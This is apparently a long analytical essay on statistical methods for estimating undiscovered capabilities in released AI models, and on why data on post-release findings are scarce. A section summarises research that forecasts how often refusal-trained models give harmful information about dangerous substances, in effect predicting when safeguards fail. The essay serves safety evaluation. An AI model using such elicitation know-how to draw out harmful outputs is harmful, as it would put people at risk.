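Suppose people have made 100 independent reports of things a released checkpoint can do. The reports describe 40 distinct findings. Twelve findings appear in one report each and six appear in two, while the other 22 account for the remaining 76 reports. Write n for the number of reports, S for the number of distinct findings, f1 for the number that appear once and f2 for the number that appear twice. The estimated chance that the next report describes something new is

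f1/n = 12/100 = 12 per cent.

Of the 100 reports, 88 describe a finding that at least one other report also describes. Each of the other 12 would have described a new finding if it had arrived last. Independent reports could have arrived in any order, so the last one had about a 12 per cent chance of describing a new finding, and the next one has nearly the same chance.

A hundred reports are too few for much precision. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which applies the estimator to facts in a model's training data, restates a guarantee that holds however common or rare the different kinds are. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives it, the error is at most

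1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 100 reports and 95 per cent confidence this comes to 52 percentage points, which is useless beside an estimate of 12. With 10,000 reports it falls to 5 points. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. A common large-sample formula for the standard error, √(f1 + 2f2 − f1²/n)/n, gives 4.7 points in the example, or a range of roughly 3 to 21 per cent.

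Fisher's alternating sum looks further ahead. If t is the number of future reports divided by the number so far, the expected number of new findings is

f1t − f2t² + f3t³ − f4t⁴ + …

With t = 1, this is the calculation for Corbet's second trip. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014) warn in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* that the estimate becomes unstable once the future sample is even moderately larger than the past one. With Corbet's counts and a trip twice as long as the original (t = 2), the first 14 terms add up to −188,220 new species, and adding the fifteenth changes the total to 8,388. Anyone with a year of reports about a model can therefore use this formula to estimate new findings over the next year, but can't usefully extend it to the next five.

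### A lower bound on the number of findings

The number of findings that exist is harder to estimate than the chance that the next report is new. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound based on the same two counts. The bias-corrected version is

S + f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)).

In the example, this gives 40 + (12 × 11)/(2 × 7), or about 49.4. There are probably at least 49 findings, so people have probably missed nine or more.

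The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose that finding i turns up λᵢ times on average in a set of reports of this size, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. The expected number of findings that never turn up is then the sum of e^(−λᵢ). The expected number that turn up once is the sum of λᵢe^(−λᵢ), and the expected number that turn up twice is half the sum of λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). The inequality implies that the expected number of missing findings is at least f1²/(2f2), where f1 and f2 here stand for the expected numbers that turn up once and twice. The formula is exact only when every finding is equally easy to come across, and otherwise gives too low a number.

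There can be far more abilities than the estimate of 49. Suppose the model has another 1,000, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given report. A hundred reports would have about a 10 per cent chance of including even one of them, so the estimate would probably stay at 49 when the true number was above 1,000. The Good–Turing figure would still be nearly right, because those abilities add only 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the next report contains a new one. The method is much better at predicting how often new abilities will soon appear than at counting all that exist.

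Chao's formula needs a count of how often each finding has come up, which public reports seldom provide. A cruder estimate needs only two separate lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many they catch again. If one team finds 20 capabilities in a model, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10, or 30. This assumes that the teams worked independently. If both had read the same blog posts, their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. If one team had tested only mathematics and the other mostly programming, the overlap would be small and the estimate too high.

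All these formulas also depend on deciding which reports describe the same finding. Botanists have the same problem, because taxonomists sometimes give a new name to a plant that already has one. The highest recent count of known plant species is twice the lowest, according to *How many species of flowering plants are there?* In the worked example, if six of the 12 findings with a single report turned out to be new descriptions of well-known ones, the chance that the next report describes a new finding would fall from 12 to 6 per cent, and the lower bound would fall from 49 to 36.

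### Curves that level off

A discovery curve allows an estimate without any record of repeats. The usual choice in software reliability, where engineers want to know how many faults a program still contains, is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Here m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, a is the total that testers would eventually find, and b is the rate at which they find each remaining fault. The curve follows from assuming that the number of new faults found per month is proportional to the number still hidden. Engineers estimate a and b from the record of faults found so far, then calculate the number remaining as a − m(t).

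Suppose people find 24 capabilities in a model in its first three months and 12 in the next three. If new findings keep halving every three months, the fitted total is a = 48, with 12 still to come. This calculation assumes that people tried equally hard in both periods. If a newer model came out in month three and people then spent half as much effort on the old one, the number of findings per unit of effort did not fall. The 36 findings then give no evidence of a ceiling, and a has no finite estimate.

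Search effort in ecology has been uneven. Deng, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Discovery pattern and species number of scale insects* that taxonomists had described an average of 30 new scale insect species a year over 250 years, but 195 in 1985 alone. According to *Protecting hidden treasures*, the number of taxonomists publishing new plant names in a decade explains 59 to 76 per cent of the variation in newly described species in Brazil, depending on the region. Attention to AI models also comes in bursts, as it did with the Erdős problems.

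Plotting findings against attempts instead of months removes this problem, but it is still hard to predict where a curve will end if it has not begun to level off. *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* fitted six kinds of levelling-off curve to the historical record of newly named groups of organisms and often found no obvious point at which discovery had started to slow. *Adapting mark-recapture methods to estimating accepted species-level diversity* says that extrapolating to an upper limit is likely to be futile for land snails, whose curve is still rising fast, because the error bars become so large.

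### Prompt fragments as species

Language-model researchers have begun to use these methods. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) examines how many theorems language models know and cites the Good–Turing literature. The application closest to post-release findings is *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026), which treats fragments of prompts as species and projects the best score that a fixed model could reach with them. Its wider subject is how well one model can explain a concept to another, and measuring this requires knowing how close a prompt is to the best possible one.

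The method begins by collecting candidate fragments, such as an instruction to leave out filler words. Spangher and colleagues drew them from web pages, a language model's suggestions and edits from earlier runs of GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts. The web pages contributed nothing in the benchmark tests. The researchers then measured how much each fragment on its own changed the model's score on 100 test items.

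The program next builds a prompt by adding the helpful fragments one at a time, starting with the most helpful, and keeps the highest-scoring combination. It tries deleting each fragment and putting back the ones it skipped. If the result does not beat the starting prompt on separate test items, the program returns the starting prompt.

The last step estimates what the search has missed. Several independent sampling runs produce some of the same fragments, and the overlap gives a Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next fragment will be new and a Chao estimate of how many fragments exist. Spangher and colleagues also fit a levelling-off curve to the scores recorded as the prompt grew, then extend it to the estimated total number of fragments to project a ceiling. The difference between the current score and that ceiling estimates the remaining elicitation gap, or at least the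 part that more fragments of this kind could close.

Spangher and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with six benchmarks. With the same number of calls to the model, its prompts beat GEPA's on four benchmarks, by up to 14 per cent, and did not differ significantly on the other two. The projections were fairly accurate over short distances. They reported an error of about 5 per cent in the middle of a run. When they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and predicted the rest, the median error was about 2 points on a 100-point scale for four to eight fragments ahead and about 3 points beyond that.

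A ceiling, however, should be judged by how often real scores exceed it, not by its typical error. Spangher and colleagues aimed for 5 per cent, but later scores exceeded the plain fitted ceiling 27 per cent of the time. They then required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score seen so far. This cut the failures to 2.4 per cent over the next eight fragments, provided the curve had at least eight points to fit. But on five of the six benchmarks the corrected ceiling equals the best score already seen, so the estimate that hundreds of fragments remain unseen has no effect on those projections.

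The unseen fragments may well be useful. On four of the five benchmarks in the comparison, fragments found only once raised scores more than fragments found three times or more. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, fragments found once raised scores by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 0.4 points for those found three times or more. If rarer fragments tend to be more useful, a curve fitted mainly to common ones will set the ceiling too low. Fragments also don't capture some useful changes, such as a change in the tone of a whole prompt.

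The estimated number of fragments is less stable than the scores. For HotpotQA it was 337, but leaving out one sampling run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. The estimate also depended on how similar two fragments had to be to count as one. Under a strict rule, almost every fragment counted as distinct, and there was no sign of a limit to their number. Under a looser rule, the same data gave about 191 fragments for one benchmark and 550 for another.

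When a stronger model suggested the HotpotQA fragments, the estimate rose from 337 to 1,061, although the model under test and the task had not changed. The first figure was an estimate of how many fragments Qwen3-8B would eventually suggest. Spangher and colleagues say their ceiling applies to more sampling of the same kind and is "never a bound over all prompts". For a benchmark with fixed answers, a bound over all prompts would be a perfect score, because some prompt contains the answers.

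### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may want to know how often a behaviour it has specified will appear across far more queries than it can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, 2025) estimates this using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima.

Their method relies on the fact that a query that fails once may succeed if repeated often enough. They call the chance that a single output shows the behaviour the query's elicitation probability, p. A test of 1,000 queries might produce no bad output and still show that some queries were much more likely than others to produce one. They use the largest values of p, and the rate at which these grow as the test gets bigger, to estimate p for the worst query in a much larger sample.

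Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many kinds of distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line at the high end:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ Aψ + B, with A negative.

They fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score to expect among n queries is the one that a share of 1/n exceeds, so

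ψ(n) = −(ln n + B)/A.

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor, where p is that query's elicitation probability. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the worst query would have a probability of 10^(−4.5) in 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4), or one in 2,400, in 100,000.

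A behaviour that is unlikely on any single query can also become likely over many queries. If each of 90,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^90,000, or about 59 per cent.

In the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether four Anthropic models would give harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used a small set to forecast how bad the worst query in a larger set would be, and compared the forecast with the actual maximum. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual maximum. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72 per cent were.

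The forecasts' average error across all the sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Many of these probabilities are tiny, so an error of that size need not matter in practice, but it would for a behaviour close to a developer's limit. The method did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

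Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific text, because a computer can calculate that directly. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled whole answers repeatedly and checked them for useful content. The forecasts in that test were right three times out of four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Extreme-value methods do not always work on language models. Spangher and colleagues used one to estimate the highest score any prompt could reach, but on every benchmark the estimate equaled the best score they had already seen, so they dropped the method.

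The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also cover only behaviours that a tester has already named, so they cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought of or estimate how many capabilities remain undiscovered. Two of the four models in the main misuse tests were base models, but the other two had been trained to refuse, so the forecasts for those two partly predict when safeguards will fail. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release will be of the same kind as those in the test. They did not study what happens when the kind changes, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

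### Why a flat curve can rise again

Public reports about a released model violate the assumptions behind all these estimates. People read each other's reports, so the reports are not independent. After a striking finding, many people repeat it and a few try close variations. The people reporting also change, since most users leave when a newer model comes out, and different groups, such as programmers and mathematicians, bring different tasks. The sample therefore does not come from a fixed population, even though the model's weights don't change.

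New methods are the most serious problem for these estimates. In the notation of the repeated-run calculations, pᵢ is the probability that an attempt with today's methods turns up finding i. If the finding needs a method that nobody has invented, pᵢ is zero, so the finding adds nothing to f1 or f2 and does not affect the discovery curve, however many attempts people make. Once somebody invents the method, pᵢ may jump to one in ten, and a curve that had been flat for a year starts to climb.

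The next table applies the formulas to the worked example after each of three changes. In the row for copied reports, another 100 people report one well-known finding. In the row for merged findings, six findings that had one report each turn out to be duplicates of well-known ones. In the row for a new method, 20 people try a new scaffold; 15 each report a finding nobody else has reported, and the other five repeat well-known findings.

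| Case | Reports | Distinct findings | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next report is new | Lower bound on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 40 | 12 | 6 | 12% | 49 |
| Copied reports | 200 | 40 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 49 |
| Merged findings | 100 | 34 | 6 | 6 | 6% | 36 |
| New method | 120 | 55 | 27 | 6 | 22.5% | 105 |

The copied reports halve the estimated chance of finding something new, even though nobody has looked harder. The new method more than doubles the lower bound after only 20 reports. The earlier figure of 49 was a correct lower bound but would have been a very poor estimate of the total.

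This has already happened on a small scale. In Epoch's repeated runs, web search brought new problems within reach while GPT-5's own curve was flattening. Changing the source of the fragments tripled the estimate by Spangher and colleagues. Ecologists expect the same effect, and *Ecosystem Services, Global Diversity, and Rate of Stonefly Species Descriptions* lists new regions and new techniques among the reasons that discovery rates change. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, similarly distinguishes extra computation, which reaches a limit within a given set-up, from new tools or information, which can move that limit.

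The estimates still bound what known methods will find, as software testing shows most clearly. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a program's different behaviours as species and an automatic tester's random inputs as samples. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies this to errors. If a long run of tests has exposed no error, then an error would be a new kind of behaviour. The chance that the next input exposes one is therefore no greater than the chance that it produces any new behaviour, which Good–Turing estimates.

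The argument carries over to capabilities if testers choose their attempts at random from a fixed description of tasks and methods. If none of the 40 findings in the example is dangerous, the chance that the next attempt of the same kind reveals a dangerous ability is at most about 12 per cent. The chance of finding anything new can only fall as testing continues, so 100 more attempts should produce at most about 12 new findings on average, dangerous or not. With 10,000 attempts and ten findings that had appeared only once, the chance that the next attempt reveals something new would be about 0.1 per cent.

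This bound is useful to a developer deciding whether another month of the same testing is worth the money. It is much less useful for judging whether a model is safe to release, because one attempt in 1,000 means many occurrences among millions of users, and because the bound no longer holds once someone uses a method that was not on the list. It also applies only to tests designed as random samples. Forum posts are not random samples, so a Good–Turing figure calculated from them has no guarantee.

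Counts of past findings contain information only about the findings that existing methods will still produce, not about those that need a method nobody has yet. A developer can make this limit explicit by calculating the estimates separately for each method and starting a new count when another method appears. Estimating how many findings need new methods would take a record of when people invented past methods and how many new findings each one produced in models already released.

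## Why systematic data are scarce

No public record shows how long after release AI capabilities were found and how large they are, although researchers publish thousands of papers a year that test language models. Most of those papers omit the dates and settings needed to compile such a record. Researchers often cannot repeat the tests because companies withdraw or change their hosted models, and few people have much reason to re-test the models that remain.

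### What papers leave out

The best evidence on reporting comes from *Frontier Lag*. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to pick out, from titles and abstracts, the 18,574 that tested at least one named model and gave a numerical result. They could get machine-readable full text for 4,766 of these, and used the same model to search it for the test date and for settings such as prompts and tools.

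| What the full text reports | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on (reasoning models only) | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the test | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Use of tools (models that can use tools only) | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

Missing test dates are the worst problem for anyone studying time to discovery. About 28 per cent of medical papers gave a date but only 5 per cent of coding papers did, and there was no clear trend over the years. When a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. They needed a date to measure how far each tested model lagged behind the best one then available. They measured this lag in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

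The median lag was 10.45 points. Assuming that the tests took place on the day of publication raises it to 14.84, and assuming that they took place a year before publication lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median was 3.52, though papers that give dates may differ in which models they test. A time to discovery calculated from these papers would be just as uncertain, because an undated test could have happened at any point between the model's release and the paper's publication.

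Many papers also fail to identify the model. Gringras and Salahshoor classified the best model tested in 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026 as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others used only the name "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor treated that as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, although people using ChatGPT in 2025 were probably using a newer model. Nobody can date a finding from such a paper, because it does not identify a checkpoint.

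The papers with full text in the audit are not a random sample. Half of them are medical, compared with 28 per cent of the rest, and medical papers give dates more often, so the true share of papers with a date may be below 18.4 per cent. The keyword search probably found only about 60 per cent of the relevant papers in the two topic areas that Gringras and Salahshoor checked. Two people labelled a sample of papers to test the language model's reading, but a language model, directed by one of them, settled their disagreements. A paper that does not mention tools may not have used any.

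Gringras and Salahshoor's audit shows that readers usually lack the information to tell which model and set-up a result applies to. But they did not re-run any evaluations, so the audit cannot show that any paper's conclusion would change with a newer model or better settings.

Stricter journals do better on some points. In a review by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, 96.9 per cent of the papers gave the model version, 50.9 per cent gave the date of the queries, and 6.3 per cent stated whether the model had web access. Software engineering has similar gaps. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) reports that eight of the studies it examined identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and that few had fixed the exact version.

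### Withdrawn models

If a paper leaves out a setting, a later researcher could in principle rerun the test, but only while the model is available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-3 models. OpenAI recommended davinci-002 as the replacement for davinci, then shut down davinci-002 too, on 28 September 2026. The next table combines these dates with the newer shutdown dates that OpenAI had announced by November 2026. The last four shutdowns in the table had not yet happened at that point.

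| Model | Release | Shutdown | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | June 2020 | 4 January 2024 | 43 |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 4 January 2024 | 22 |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4, second version | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, August version | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
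| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |

These lifetimes limit the delays anyone can observe. Researchers first measured the effect of step-by-step prompting on davinci 23 months after outsiders got access to it. If OpenAI had kept davinci for only 16 months, as with GPT-5, it would have withdrawn the model in October 2021, and nobody outside the company could have made that measurement, leaving only users' descriptions from July 2020. Shorter lifetimes therefore make recorded delays shorter on average, even if people find capabilities no faster.

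*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of software that depends on hosted models, cites trackers that put the typical model lifetime at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. OpenAI's main versions have lasted longer, but some variants have not. It shut down the chat version of GPT-5.2 in August 2026, eight months after releasing GPT-5.2. Other companies also withdraw models quickly. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026 on 60 to 114 days' notice, and Google shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash family on 1 June 2026.

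These retirements affect a large share of published research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 41.6 per cent of these mentions, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In only 2.9 per cent had the model already been retired when the paper came out, so in most cases readers had some time to repeat the test.

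Researchers sometimes have little time to study a model before its provider withdraws it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit, reports that a month after the measurements, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight model variants compared, and concludes that the study could no longer be run. One of the four was a version of Gemma 3, which Google released with open weights, so someone with suitable hardware could still run a copy, though its settings might not match the provider's.

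Outside researchers can also lose a way of testing a model while the model stays available. OpenAI stopped new fine-tuning runs on davinci-002 in October 2024, almost two years before it withdrew the model. It no longer lets new customers fine-tune its models through its self-serve platform, and existing customers will lose the option on 6 January 2027. After that, researchers who rely on the platform will no longer be able to use light fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities in OpenAI's hosted models.

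### Changes under the same name

A model that is still available may not be the one that earlier researchers tested. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The June version of GPT-4 was also less willing to answer sensitive questions. They found evidence that it had become worse at following instructions, which may have lowered some of its scores without any loss of the underlying ability.

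The two versions of GPT-4 are separate checkpoints, so the changes between them are not post-release findings. But when a paper reports a result for "GPT-4" without naming the version, the time to discovery is unclear. For example, a new ability documented in September 2023 took six months to find if the model was the March version, but three months if it was the June version.

Changes are also hard to detect from outside, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in tests by Chen and colleagues, the same version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when asked again. It also describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under one model name on two occasions, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.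 The results alone do not establish whether the provider had switched the name to an updated model or changed something else, such as a hidden instruction.

### Keeping old weights

A company can stop serving a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It listed the loss of research on past models as a downside of retiring them, but said the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

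OpenAI's retirement policy requires at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. The policy does not commit OpenAI to keeping the weights.

Keeping a retired model's weights does not give outsiders access to the model. Anthropic has made one exception, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). API access is more useful for re-testing because researchers need to send many requests with fixed settings. Anthropic has not promised to keep other retired models available in this way.

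A developer that keeps its old weights could also try new methods on them without paying to serve the models to the public. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because developers don't have to publish the results.

### Few reasons to test an old model again

Researchers do still test old models. GPT-4o was the most common main model in the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor collected from the first quarter of 2026, when it was nearly two years old. But such a paper helps measure a capability found after release only if someone has also scored the same checkpoint on the same tasks with a different method, which is rare.

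Published measurements of how much each part of a set-up adds to a benchmark score are rare, as Gringras and Salahshoor found when they tried to break down one score. They chose SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because few benchmarks have as many public results. Starting from 80.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, they considered nine changes that would weaken the set-up, such as turning off reasoning or using a simpler scaffold, and looked for published evidence of how much each one lowered the score. They found direct measurements for three of the nine, and all three also involved a change of model. They estimated the other six from the nearest available experiments.

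When Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds, they also lacked the data over time to show how much room for improvement remained.

Researchers and companies probably have little incentive to keep testing old models. Few people will use a higher score from a two-year-old model, while the same work on the newest model might set a record. Companies want customers to switch to newer models, and OpenAI's retirement list gives a newer replacement for almost every model it shuts down. New scaffolds may also work poorly with old models. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains its models inside its own scaffold, Claude Code, and adjusts the scaffold to fit them. If so, running an old model in the latest version could understate what later methods can get from it.

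Much of the relevant information is private. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 AI Index, an annual Stanford University report cited by Gringras and Salahshoor. Developers keep methods private as well as results, and outsiders cannot date a method they have never seen. The code behind Claude Code, for example, became public in March 2026 only because of an accidental leak.

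Data on failures are also missing, partly because people seldom report them. Academic papers do report what models cannot do, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. A claim such as "AI cannot diagnose this disease" is not usable as a censored case, because it does not specify which checkpoint failed, by what date and with what method.

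Benchmarks also fall out of use before a long series of scores can form. The people who maintain and pay for them mostly want to compare the newest models, so they have little reason to keep running a benchmark that those models have finished. FrontierMath's hardest tier, for example, can no longer show progress at the frontier, but it could still measure gains in GPT-5, which has most of the problems left to solve. Corrections to a benchmark also interrupt a series.

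### Whether old models still matter

Researchers have little reason to study what else a hosted model such as GPT-3 could do once it has been shut down. Newer models are more capable, and a new finding about a model that nobody can run has no direct use.

Open-weight models are different because no company can take them back once people have downloaded them. A method invented in 2028 will work on weights from 2026, and the developer cannot add safeguards to the copies. Findings about these models therefore remain relevant to misuse for as long as people keep copies.

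The delays on older models are also the only evidence for forecasting delays on new ones. A developer needs data from models at least two years old to estimate how likely people are to find a dangerous ability in the second year after release. By November 2026, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was the only model in the table above that was that old and still available.

Such a forecast could still be wrong. Developers now train models to reason in steps, and more people test new models, starting with more methods, so the delay for GPT-3 is a poor guide to how long a similar gap would last today. A forecaster would need delays from several generations, rather than one famous case, to see whether they are getting shorter. Researchers would have to collect the data for each generation while its models are still available.

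### What a usable record would contain

Each entry would cover one attempt by one checkpoint, with one method, on one task. It would give the dates of the model's release, the method's first publication and the test, as well as the budget, the version of the task and its answer key, and the result, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, that would supply part of this. The next table matches its 13 items to the needs of a discovery record.

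| What the record needs | Matching items in VERSIO-AI | What the items do not ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 (exact model version), 2 (provider and access method), 4 (tier within the model family) | Release date |
| Date of the test | 3 (access or evaluation dates) | Nothing |
| Method | 7 to 11 (reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy) | Date when somebody first published the method |
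| Budget | 8 (reasoning effort or budget), 12 (sampling settings and runs per question) | Total tokens and cost |
| Tasks | None | Task list, benchmark version and corrections |
| Failures | 12 (runs per question) | Result of each run, and methods that did not help |

The other three items concern interpretation: the kind of claim a paper makes, what it compares the model with, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. The checklist is meant to help readers judge one paper, whereas a discovery record has to connect tests that different people ran years apart. Some gaps are easy to fill, since anyone with an exact model version can usually look up its release date, but only the researcher may know which methods failed.

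Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit the model version, the kind of claim or, where it applies, the reasoning mode. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification instead requires the model version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The specification's rule would be more useful for measuring time to discovery, because more than four-fifths of the papers lack a test date.

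It is too early to know whether journals will adopt either rule. The share of papers that report every applicable setting rose from 0.6 per cent in 2023 to 3.0 per cent in 2026, before the checklist could have had much effect. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat the audit in 2028.

Better reporting would still leave most old models without a second test, so someone would also have to run new methods on them. Suppose a group tries one new method each quarter on five open-weight models, using 200 tasks and four attempts per task. The 4,000 attempts each quarter would cost $2,000 at 50 cents each, or up to $1.2 million at the $300 limit that Epoch AI sets for its hardest open problems. The group would not have to repeat earlier methods, because the weights do not change and the old results stay valid as long as the tasks do. Hosted models would need more planning because providers shut them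 down. If GPT-5.1 shuts down on schedule after 17 months, a group that began on its release day could fit in only six quarterly tests.
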